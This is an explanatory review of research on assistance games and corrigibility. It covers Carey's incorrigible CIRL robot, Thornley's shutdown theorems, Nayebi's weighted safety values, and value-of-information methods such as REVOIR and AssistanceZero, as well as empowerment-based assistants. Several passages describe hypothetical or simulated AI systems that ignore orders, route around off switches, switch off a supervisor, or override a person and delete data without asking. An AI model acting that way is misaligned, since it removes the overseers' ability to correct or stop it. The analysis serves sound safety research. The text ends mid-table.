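So far, the assistant's list of possible rewards has included the right one. Astral Codex Ten illustrates what can happen when the right one is missing, using an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The system is uncertain only about the colour, so it might listen to people about that, but nothing they said would change its plan to make paperclips.

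Milli and colleagues studied a less extreme version. Their robot assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and infers the weights. It follows an order only if the ordered action would be best under some weights it considers possible. Suppose a coding assistant considers only rewards for correct code and speed, and already knows which customer record the programmer would keep. She tells it to leave the choice to her. Under every reward the assistant considers, this order only wastes time, so it treats the order as a mistake and picks the record itself. Repeating the order doesn't help, because the assistant can't learn from orders about a feature it doesn't have.

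In simulations with ten reward features, robots whose models lacked some of them were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still ended up with the full benefit of acting on their own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

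They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first few orders, whatever it thinks of them, and checks whether its model could have explained each one taken alone. If it often couldn't, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. With ten trial orders, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test relies on estimating the reward by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable. Another advantage of this method is that a wrong value of $\beta$ doesn't change what the robot does.

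*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a case that passes the test and still goes wrong. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game.) A robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it attempts either. The person always orders the good action. Because the robot predicts her orders perfectly, it concludes that its model is sound, stops obeying her, and performs the bad action from then on.

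In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus into a plus.

| | True value of the risky action | Value calculated by the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 2 | 2 |
| $\theta = 1$ | −50 | 54 |

A correct robot infers $\theta$ from the person's order and does what is best for her. To a faulty robot, the risky action looks better than the safe one whatever $\theta$ is, so even if it is quite uncertain about $\theta$, that uncertainty has no effect on what it does. In the 5% of cases in which the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes well, the average result is −1.05, and she would be better off without the robot.

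An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to respond to it. The faulty robot compares 0 for switching off with 2 or 54 for continuing, so it continues. Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to stop on command. The person can order the safe action and, if the robot starts the risky one anyway, tell it to stop. She gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

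The rule works only while the robot stays where the person can use the switch. The faulty robot takes any route to the risky outcome that bypasses the switch. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the correct robot shut down as well, so nobody gains anything. Setting that reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect makes it indifferent to being stopped, but then even the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

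Carey chose the numbers to make a point. If the loss were smaller than 29 instead of 50, the robot without a switch would be worth having on average. But the faulty robot ignores orders no matter how large the loss is.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about its own formula. If the faulty robot allowed a 10% chance that the formula's sign was wrong, and assumed that the person gives a wrong order once in 200 times, an order to take the safe action would raise the probability of a sign error to about 92%, and the robot would obey. Carey answers that designers would have to anticipate every error that could matter, including errors in how the robot classifies actions, and that reasoning about all of them is computationally infeasible. He wants shutdown to depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify and that the robot has no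 incentive to remove or avoid. He thinks such a system could probably be described as an assistance game.

### Ranking deference above the task

If deference based on uncertainty is fragile, designers could make the assistant defer for some other reason, but this is harder than it sounds. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when this means giving up something else they value.

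Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing an agent's interest in how long it runs by training it to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an assistant might prefer good code to bad code after ten more steps, but it would have no preference between working for ten more steps and stopping now. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the probability of being shut down early. It would therefore gain nothing by avoiding shutdown, however certain it was of its reward. This addresses shutdown but not smaller decisions, such as which customer record to keep, where the assistant runs equally long either way.

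*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. (A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) The assistant maximises the weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for bypassing the person.

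For example, suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while waiting for approval has a weight of 73, truthfulness 42 and caution 41. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so acting lowers the total score by 146. The assistant could gain at most 145 elsewhere (84 from truthfulness, 41 from caution and 20 from the task), so it waits. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* shows why the gaps between the weights matter. In that 2026 simulation, an agent switched off its supervisor once the reward for serving her fell below about 0.82 of the reward it could get by itself.

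Nayebi contrasts his design with methods that merge everything into one learned reward. His weighted sum is also a single number, but designers choose how much weight deference gets. In ordinary RLHF, that weight depends on what the annotators' ratings happen to imply.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the assistant's best policy is to wait for approval whenever it can, keep the off switch working and tell the truth. This holds however confident the assistant is, even if it knows things the person doesn't, and however often the person makes mistakes. It also holds if the task reward is wrong, because that reward has too little weight to change the best policy.

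The scores for deference and the rest still have to be right. If the assistant learns them, Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the error in the scores. His theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much stronger than a limit on the mean-squared error his abstract describes. A small average error is not enough, as shown by the example in which one kind of draft in 1,000 was overrated.

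The guarantee for longer tasks is weaker. It requires each safety margin (the 146 minus 145 in the example is one) to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and the largest weighted task score, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The margin for deference is always smaller than $2B_{\max}$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one half, which means that each step counts less than half as much as the one before. Even then, the number of steps alone multiplies the bound by more than 1,000 over a task of ten steps. As it stands, the theorem offers little assurance about an agent that works for hours.

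An assistant that always defers may still do harm. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. He uses a result from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) to show that his design benefits the person on average. He assumes that switching the assistant off is not itself harmful on average and that the person is vigilant, meaning that she stops the assistant whenever its action looks worse than shutdown given what she has seen and been told. *Human Control* also supports putting obedience first. If an agent has any chance of ignoring an order to stop, then for some vigilant person, having the agent is worse than shutting it down.

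Vigilance may be the hardest assumption to meet, because the design makes it harder to stay vigilant. The assistant asks for approval of every action, including the name of each loop variable, because no amount of time saved for the programmer can outweigh the score for waiting. Someone who gets hundreds of these requests a day is likely to start approving them without reading them, as the programmer in the opening example did with a single forty-line block.

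## When should the assistant act, ask or wait?

An assistant can limit its questions to those whose answers are worth the interruption, rather than seeking approval for everything or guessing at everything. In the A-or-B example, at $p = 0.8$, finishing the code for the best guess is worth 6.8 to the programmer and leaving the choice to her is worth 7. Suppose the assistant can also ask which record to keep. With her answer, it writes the right code, which is worth 10. Subtracting 1 for the effort of reading and answering the question makes asking worth 9, more than either alternative.

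The value of information of a question is how much better the assistant expects to do with the answer than without it, before counting the cost of asking:

$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $a$ is what the assistant does, and $U(a)$ is the value of that action to the person. In the example, the expected value is 10 with the answer and at most 7 without it, so the value of information is 3, and a question is worth asking if it lowers the expected value by less than 3. At $p = 0.95$, finishing is worth 9.2 and the answer adds only 0.8, so the assistant should finish without asking. The break-even point is $p = 0.9375$. An assistant that cannot ask takes over at $p = 0.8125$ and above, so the option of asking prevents some takeovers.

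Asking also lets her make the decision without having to do all the work herself. If making the choice herself is worth $v$, an assistant that is certain of the answer should still ask when $v$ is greater than 1. If it could not ask, it should hold back only when $v$ is greater than 3. But an assistant that counts only outcomes will not ask, because the value of information is zero when it already knows the answer.

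### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose the assistant points out which record it kept and rewrites the code if the programmer objects. A wrong guess then leaves her with a total of 8 instead of −6, so finishing without asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 8 = 9.6$, more than asking. With these numbers, acting first is better whenever the assistant's guess is more likely right than wrong.

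This works only if she notices the mistake. If she notices with probability $q$, and otherwise ends up with −6, finishing is worth $6.8 + 2.8q$, which exceeds 9 only when $q$ is above about 0.79. The programmer who skimmed forty lines and missed the lost sign-up order would probably notice less often than that.

Some mistakes also can't be corrected, such as a script deleting the newer records when nobody has made a backup. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, study agents that avoid irreparable errors by asking for help. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in their setting also earns high reward, meaning that its total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than the time it has been running. Over a long enough run, this kind of caution lowers reward only slightly on average.

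### Learning while acting

Suppose the programmer goes into a meeting before the assistant can ask. The assistant needs 50 minutes to write the parts of the remaining program that are the same whichever record she wants to keep, and 10 minutes to write the part that depends on her choice. An assistant that must settle on a reward before it starts can either act on its guess or do nothing until she returns. One that expects to keep learning can write the shared parts first, then ask her when she comes out.

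Shah, Freire and colleagues made this argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). An assistant that fits its reward before it plans can't plan for an answer it will get later, so it has no reason to keep an option open. In an assistance game, it can plan to write the shared code and then do whichever of A and B she asks for. The difference matters less when she can answer every question before the work begins.

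Reward learning can be more selective than this contrast suggests. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. An assistant need not ask a programmer whether she prefers tabs or spaces if her editor reformats the file anyway. An assistance game accounts for this automatically, but *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a reward learner a similar ability. The method chooses the queries that help most in finding a good policy, instead of trying to reduce error in the reward everywhere. It clearly outperformed earlier methods in simulated driving and robot-control tasks. However, if the designer stops the learning before the work begins, the assistant still loses the benefit of later answers.

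Planning around later answers takes far more computation. Shah and colleagues showed that once a designer has fixed a model of the person, an assistance game becomes a planning problem in which the assistant cannot directly observe what the person wants. Such problems are intractable in general, and for years researchers mostly worked on small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer.

### AssistanceZero: acting or waiting

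In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The task is to build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can see only the blocks and what the person does. Every correct placement or removal adds 1 to both players' reward, and every incorrect one subtracts 1.

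If the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a stone block belongs in a certain cell, placing it there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. At a probability of 0.4, placing it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. The assistant needs to know much less about the house to dig the foundation than to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works by trial and error without planning ahead. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early placements were wrong and lost points. They then rewarded it only for its own moves and added a training signal for placing the right blocks, which raised its contribution to about 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own moves could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the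 person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. The shared reward doesn't create this incentive, since a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with search. The network takes in the history of the game and estimates four things: how promising each of the assistant's moves is, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs in each cell of the finished house, and what the person will do next. To choose a move, the assistant simulates many possible continuations:

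1. It picks a promising move of its own.
2. It samples the person's reply from the network's predictions.
3. It scores the result by averaging over the houses it considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it has not yet explored, and uses the network's estimate of the reward from there.

The search simulates a move more often if it leads to good continuations, and the assistant favours the moves simulated most. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the search results, the rewards, the true houses and the person's moves. With one simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's placements and removals from 200 to 158. Together they completed about 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone.

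The assistant learns to help whoever it practises with, so the choice of simulated builder matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared several ways to simulate human builders. In five minutes, real people completed 42% of a house, while simulated builders trained to maximise reward, including one that approximates the Boltzmann-rational model, completed more than 95%. A builder that purely imitated the recordings completed 17%, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a combination that searches for high-reward moves while staying close to the imitated behaviour, which completed 44%. When they paired each assistant with every simulated builder, the assistants that had practised with reward maximisers did worst.

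Two other assistants were trained by methods that resemble the training of language models. The first learned to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, much as a code-completion model learns from existing programs, and it acted only when it was confident. The second was the first one fine-tuned to imitate the experienced human helper. Each saved a simulated builder only four or five of the 245 actions needed when working alone, while the assistant from the assistance game saved about 65.

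Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

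This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty can help real people in a fairly complex task, but it doesn't show how such an assistant compares with one trained by RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant, partly because an annotator could hardly judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine recorded sessions of human help to learn from.

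The assistant in this experiment can act or wait, but it cannot ask. That may do little harm in Minecraft, where the person can remove a wrong block. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating each message as a move in an assistance game, which would give the assistant a reason to ask questions. They also suggest representing a programmer's goal as a set of tests, some hidden from her. The assistant would then gain by finding bugs she has missed, though this reward would still leave out $v$.

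### REVOIR: acting or asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of information to assistants that converse in ordinary language. Its method, REVOIR, needs no additional training. It uses an existing language model to make the estimates, then compares two numbers.

The language model first proposes a handful of hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation. For the programmer, these might be "keep the older record" with a weight of 0.8 and "keep the newer one" with 0.2. It then drafts several questions. To evaluate one, REVOIR picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights, has the model answer as a user with that intention would, updates the weights and estimates how good the best action would then be. REVOIR asks its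 best question only if

$$V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$$

where $V^{\text{ask}}$ is the average result of acting after the answer, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, $V^{\text{act}}$ includes the expected benefit of a correction, minus its cost. With the payoffs above, REVOIR would compare 9 with 6.8 and ask, or compare 9 with 9.6 and act.

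REVOIR cannot choose to leave the work to the person. If the programmer is concentrating and a question carries a penalty of 4, asking is worth 6 and finishing the code is worth 6.8, so REVOIR would finish it, even though leaving it to her is worth 7. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that users delegate all such actions to the assistant, and they defer tasks where both can act to future work.

Researchers tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions and on simulated cooking tasks, in which the assistant had to prepare a dish without knowing the user's preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for types of user it had not seen and 59% for types that appeared as examples in its instructions. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as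 REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference scored 1, so REVOIR seems to have asked few questions mainly because it estimated that more answers would help little.

On the factual questions, the researchers compared REVOIR with two other versions. One asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most, whether or not the answer would improve the result, and the other asks until it is sure enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, both were almost as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test using a small open model, where users could correct wrong answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

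Ordinary reasoning agents think in text before each step but have no explicit rule for when a question is worthwhile, and they seldom asked any. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above its low setting, it asked very few questions, and other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models spent the extra effort improving their answers rather than checking whether they had understood the request. If that is right, a more capable reasoner may override people more often, because it produces a better answer to a request it has misunderstood.

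Language models played the users in all these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is reasonable support for using simulated users in the factual task. But a simulated user always has time to reply and never loses its train of thought, so the tests are weak evidence of how many questions a real person would tolerate.

### Training a model to ask

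Developers can also train a model to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF discourages this because annotators rate single replies, and a question looks incomplete beside a finished answer. The remedy, as with stopping early, is to rate replies by what happens later in the conversation. A question then scores 9 and a guess 6.8.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a family of methods, including CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), that fine-tune a model to maximise the quality of its subsequent responses. The model needs no simulated conversations when it is in use, so it takes less compute to run than REVOIR. However, most of these methods assume a fixed penalty for asking the user a question. A model trained with a penalty of 1 may keep interrupting a programmer for whom the right penalty is now 4, while a REVOIR user can change the setting.

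### Reading more into what the person does

An assistant can sometimes avoid having to ask a question by learning more from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives the example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes, each of which needs two more blocks. The wide shape needs both at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and then the robot places the other.

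Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a prior probability $b$ of only 0.25. She places her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, because either block could come first. A robot that assumes she is simply building efficiently therefore concludes that the probability of the wide shape is

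$$\frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

The assistant puts the last block on top, which completes the tall shape. It would also have built the tall shape if she had started with a block on top. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she can't get the wide shape whatever move she makes, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't change this.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chooses her move partly to inform it. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could just as easily have placed her block on top, which would have left no doubt. Since she placed it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the wide shape and helps her build it. The paper proves that this reasoning gives the best possible result after a single move if every goal has its own signal, no signal has a downside for the person, and both players are almost perfectly rational. Many real tasks will not meet these conditions,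 and the paper tests the method only by calculation, with no human participants.

The method can also backfire with people who are not trying to send signals. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and the rest want the tall one, but those who want the tall shape are equally likely to start with a block on top or not. The literal robot builds the right shape 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right for everyone who wants the wide shape but for only half of the others, or 62.5% overall. It does better than the literal robot only if more than two thirds of the people who want the tall shape start with a block on top.

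*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges the concern that pragmatic robots depend more heavily on their model of the person, but argues that they also respond more to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. In the example, a person who knows the convention can always get the shape she wants from the pragmatic robot, whereas nobody can get the wide shape from the literal one. That is an advantage for someone who wants to choose the shape herself, even if the average result is worse among people who have never heard of the convention.

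People who use the same assistant every day may have time to learn a joint strategy with it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, where the assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such games, and measures success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

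### What does an interruption cost?

Whether the assistant should ask depends on how much the question would burden the user, and someone else usually has to supply that number. In the factual task, REVOIR based it on word count, with no penalty up to a set length and a steadily growing one beyond it. But even a three-word question can break a programmer's concentration, and a long one may be welcome when she has just finished a task. *More Than Irrational* (2025) addresses this problem more directly by training an assistant to choose between doing nothing, suggesting an action and giving a memory hint, based on an estimate of the user's mental state. The assistant's reward balances the benefit of helping against a penalty for intervening, but that penalty still has to come from the designer or from data about the user.

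Evaluating each question separately can also miss their combined effect. Thirty questions a day may each seem worth asking, but together they can make the programmer less attentive, as constant requests for approval would. If she picks the wrong option with probability $e$ and the assistant follows her answer, asking is worth $9 - 16e$, which is less than the value of leaving the choice to her if she is wrong more than one time in eight.

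Considering one question at a time can also make an assistant ask too little. Suppose the right record depends on which database each record came from and which database the user trusts. Either answer alone leaves the odds at 50:50, but both together identify the right record. Acting immediately is worth 2, acting after one answer is worth 1, and acting after both is worth 8. An assistant that looks only one question ahead compares just the first two values, so it guesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this short horizon among REVOIR's limitations. An assistant could sometimes avoid the problem by asking both questions in one message.

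### Every method needs a model of the person

All these assistants decide when to act by predicting what the person will do or say next, so errors in their model of the person carry over into that decision. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tests one such error in a setting where the person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns by trying them. Assistance improved the results of most simulated learners, but an assistant that ignored the person's learning could do worse than no assistance. A coding assistant would make the same mistake if it treated a programmer's first attempt with an unfamiliar library as a settled preference.

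Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an internal user model that deliberately differed from the simulated user, and they report that it handled inaccuracies reasonably well. A harder case is an intention that none of its hypotheses covers. Suppose each hypothesis is that the programmer wants to keep either the older or the newer record, and those favoring the older one have a combined weight of 0.95, but the programmer wants a merged record that keeps both names. The assistant simulates answers only from its hypotheses, so none of them includes merging. It calculates that a question would add 0.8, less than the penalty of 1 for asking, and deletes the newer record without asking.

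## Can an assistant help without inferring a reward?

In the last example, the assistant deleted a customer record because none of its hypotheses covered merging. An assistant that doesn't keep a list of possible goals can't leave the right one out. It could instead aim to keep the choice between the records open until the programmer makes it, whatever her goal is. Researchers who take this approach usually train the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next.

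### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Here the two things are the person's action $A$ and a later state $S'$, given the current state $s$:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = \sum_{a,\,s'} P(a, s' \mid s)\, \log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s)}$$

The fraction is the probability of a later state after a particular action, divided by its overall probability. Suppose the programmer is equally likely to keep the older or the newer record, and the program does what she chooses. Each result has a probability of one half before she acts, and afterwards one of them is certain. The fraction is 2, its logarithm is 1, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant writes code that keeps the older record whatever she types, her action makes no difference, so the fraction is 1 and her empowerment is 0 bits.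 If the assistant follows her choice 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, her empowerment is 0.53 bits.

Empowerment differs between these cases even when the finished code is the same, because it depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently.

Only distinct results count toward a person's control. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and another leads to the same place as a third. Opening all four gives the person no more control than opening the two useful ones.

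There are two versions of the measure, and the choice between them can affect who should decide. According to Du and colleagues, Klyubin and others defined empowerment in 2005 as the largest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses what it calls effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. If the programmer keeps the older record 90% of the time, the first version gives 1 bit and the second gives 0.47. If she always keeps the older record, the second gives 0 bits even when she makes every choice herself. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore has no reason to leave her a decision she always makes the same way, although she may still want to make it.

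### AvE: keeping many end states within reach

Du and colleagues call their method AvE, short for "assistance via empowerment". They add the person's empowerment to whatever else the assistant should care about, such as avoiding collisions:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The designer chooses the weight $c_{\text{emp}}$. In the grid with the heavy blocks, the assistant estimates empowerment without using where the person wants to go. It simulates 1,000 random sequences of moves and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states.

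The full comparison with goal inference covers a person walled in at the centre of the grid and one walled in at a corner. Each table cell gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those successful trials.

| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
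| Goal inference, two candidates, right one missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Empowerment was more reliable than goal inference when the list of goals was long or wrong, but the person being helped needed almost twice as many steps as with goal inference from a short, correct list. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the designer can supply such a list. They also suggest combining the two methods. If a person were stuck beside a block that covered the goal, an assistant that switched from goal inference to empowerment would move the block away.

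Counting end states is too slow for real-time use and makes little sense where positions vary continuously, so Du and colleagues also tried a shortcut. It simulates a few random sequences of actions and measures how widely the end states are spread. However, end states can be widely spread even when the person has no control over them. If the assistant tossed a coin to decide which record to keep, the results would vary as much as if the programmer had chosen, yet her empowerment would be zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut assumes equal noise everywhere. In the grid, it occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, and the person needed more steps than with the full calculation.

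They tested the shortcut with 20 people in the Lunar Lander game, using a copilot based on the one by Reddy and colleagues. Each participant flew 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it, and both copilots kept learning during play. The success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it was trained with the bonus, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55 without it. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

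Both copilots also received a reward for landing in the right place, so the study shows that empowerment can usefully supplement a task reward, but not that it can replace one. When the empowerment weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a hovering craft can still reach many places and a landed one can't. The objective meant to protect the pilot's control then prevented the pilot from landing.

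### ESR: learning how much each action matters

AvE looks at what a person could do by acting at random, which may include many things that nobody would want to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proposes a method called ESR (empowerment via successor representations), which learns from what the person actually does. It maximises

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

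where $a_t^H$ is the person's action at step $t$ and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. The sum includes future steps, so the assistant can give up some of the person's control now to give her more later. In a test on the grid, a version that considered only the current step did much worse.

The difficulty is to estimate the mutual information without a model of the environment. ESR does this in three stages:

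1. It records what both players do and which states follow.
2. It trains one set of networks to pick out the later state that really followed a given moment from among later states taken from other moments. These networks see the current state and both players' actions. A second set does the same without seeing the person's action.
3. It subtracts the second score from the first. With ideal training, what remains is the logarithm of how much more likely the later state becomes once the person's action is known, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best policy.

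Suppose soup ends up in the left-hand pot in half of all games, but in 90% of games where the person has just put an onion there. ESR then gives the assistant a reward of $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85. If the soup ends up there half the time whatever the person does, the reward is 0. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the assistant on this reward. The assistant therefore still maximises a learned estimate, but of the person's influence rather than her preferences.

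### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

Someone could have a great deal of influence and still not get what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives conditions under which the two are connected. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\beta$ is the person's reliability, $e$ is about 2.718, and $J$ is her average reward over all the things she might want, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula uses natural logarithms, so empowerment is measured in nats, not bits. With $\beta = 1$, an empowerment of 0.01 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.04 guarantees at least 0.54. With $\beta = 10$, the same values guarantee only 0.027 and 0.054. Raising empowerment raises this minimum, but the person's actual reward can still fall if it started above the minimum.

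The theorem also assumes that every possible reward over states is equally likely. Under this assumption, the programmer would be as likely to want to corrupt the customer file as to clean it up. The paper notes that a more realistic distribution would require a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want. A designer would have to find out which states those are, which would bring back some of the inference the method avoids.

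The theorem also assumes that the person can eventually reach any state. A script that deletes the only copy of a record violates this assumption, unless something resets the environment afterwards. Finally, the theorem assumes that the person takes the assistant's policy into account when she acts, which is hard for someone using an assistant for the first time.

The proof relies on rewards throughout. It shows that over a long horizon, empowerment can't exceed the information the person's actions carry about her reward function. ESR can run without inferring what she wants, but its guarantee applies only to someone who behaves as if she had a consistent reward.

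### Results in a simulated kitchen

On a harder version of the grid with up to ten blocks, ESR earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. With only two blocks, the methods ended up earning about the same reward, although ESR learned more slowly. The larger test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained by imitation played the role of the person, and the table shows the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

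| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the best result in every layout, but this is weak evidence against reward inference in general. The reward-inference method it beat did no better than random movement in Coordination Ring, only slightly better in Asymmetric Advantages, and much worse in Cramped Room. AssistanceZero, which does infer the person's goal, clearly helped both simulated and real builders in Minecraft, though nobody has compared it with ESR on the same task.

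In one Coordination Ring episode, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The objective encourages this kind of help, which followed the person's lead and gave her action more effect. Finishing the other pot might have produced soup sooner.

ESR also needs to observe the person's actions and practise with her by trial and error. That is easy with a simulated cook but would be tedious for a programmer, who would have to put up with the assistant's early mistakes. The paper did not test ESR with real people.

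### Empower: writing only what is predictable

Ellis and colleagues' method, Empower, learns from existing text instead of inferring a reward. It assumes that when a person's next words are easy to predict, writing them herself gives her little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant can write them for her. When they are hard to predict, the assistant should stop.

To make a training example, Empower takes a finished program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each of the tokens that follow is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation, of length $i$, for which

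$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the continuation, and $\eta$ is a threshold. In other words, the product of the token probabilities must stay above $2^{-\eta}$. In the simulated experiments $\eta$ was 0.32, so the product had to stay above 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have these probabilities:

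| Token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.25 |

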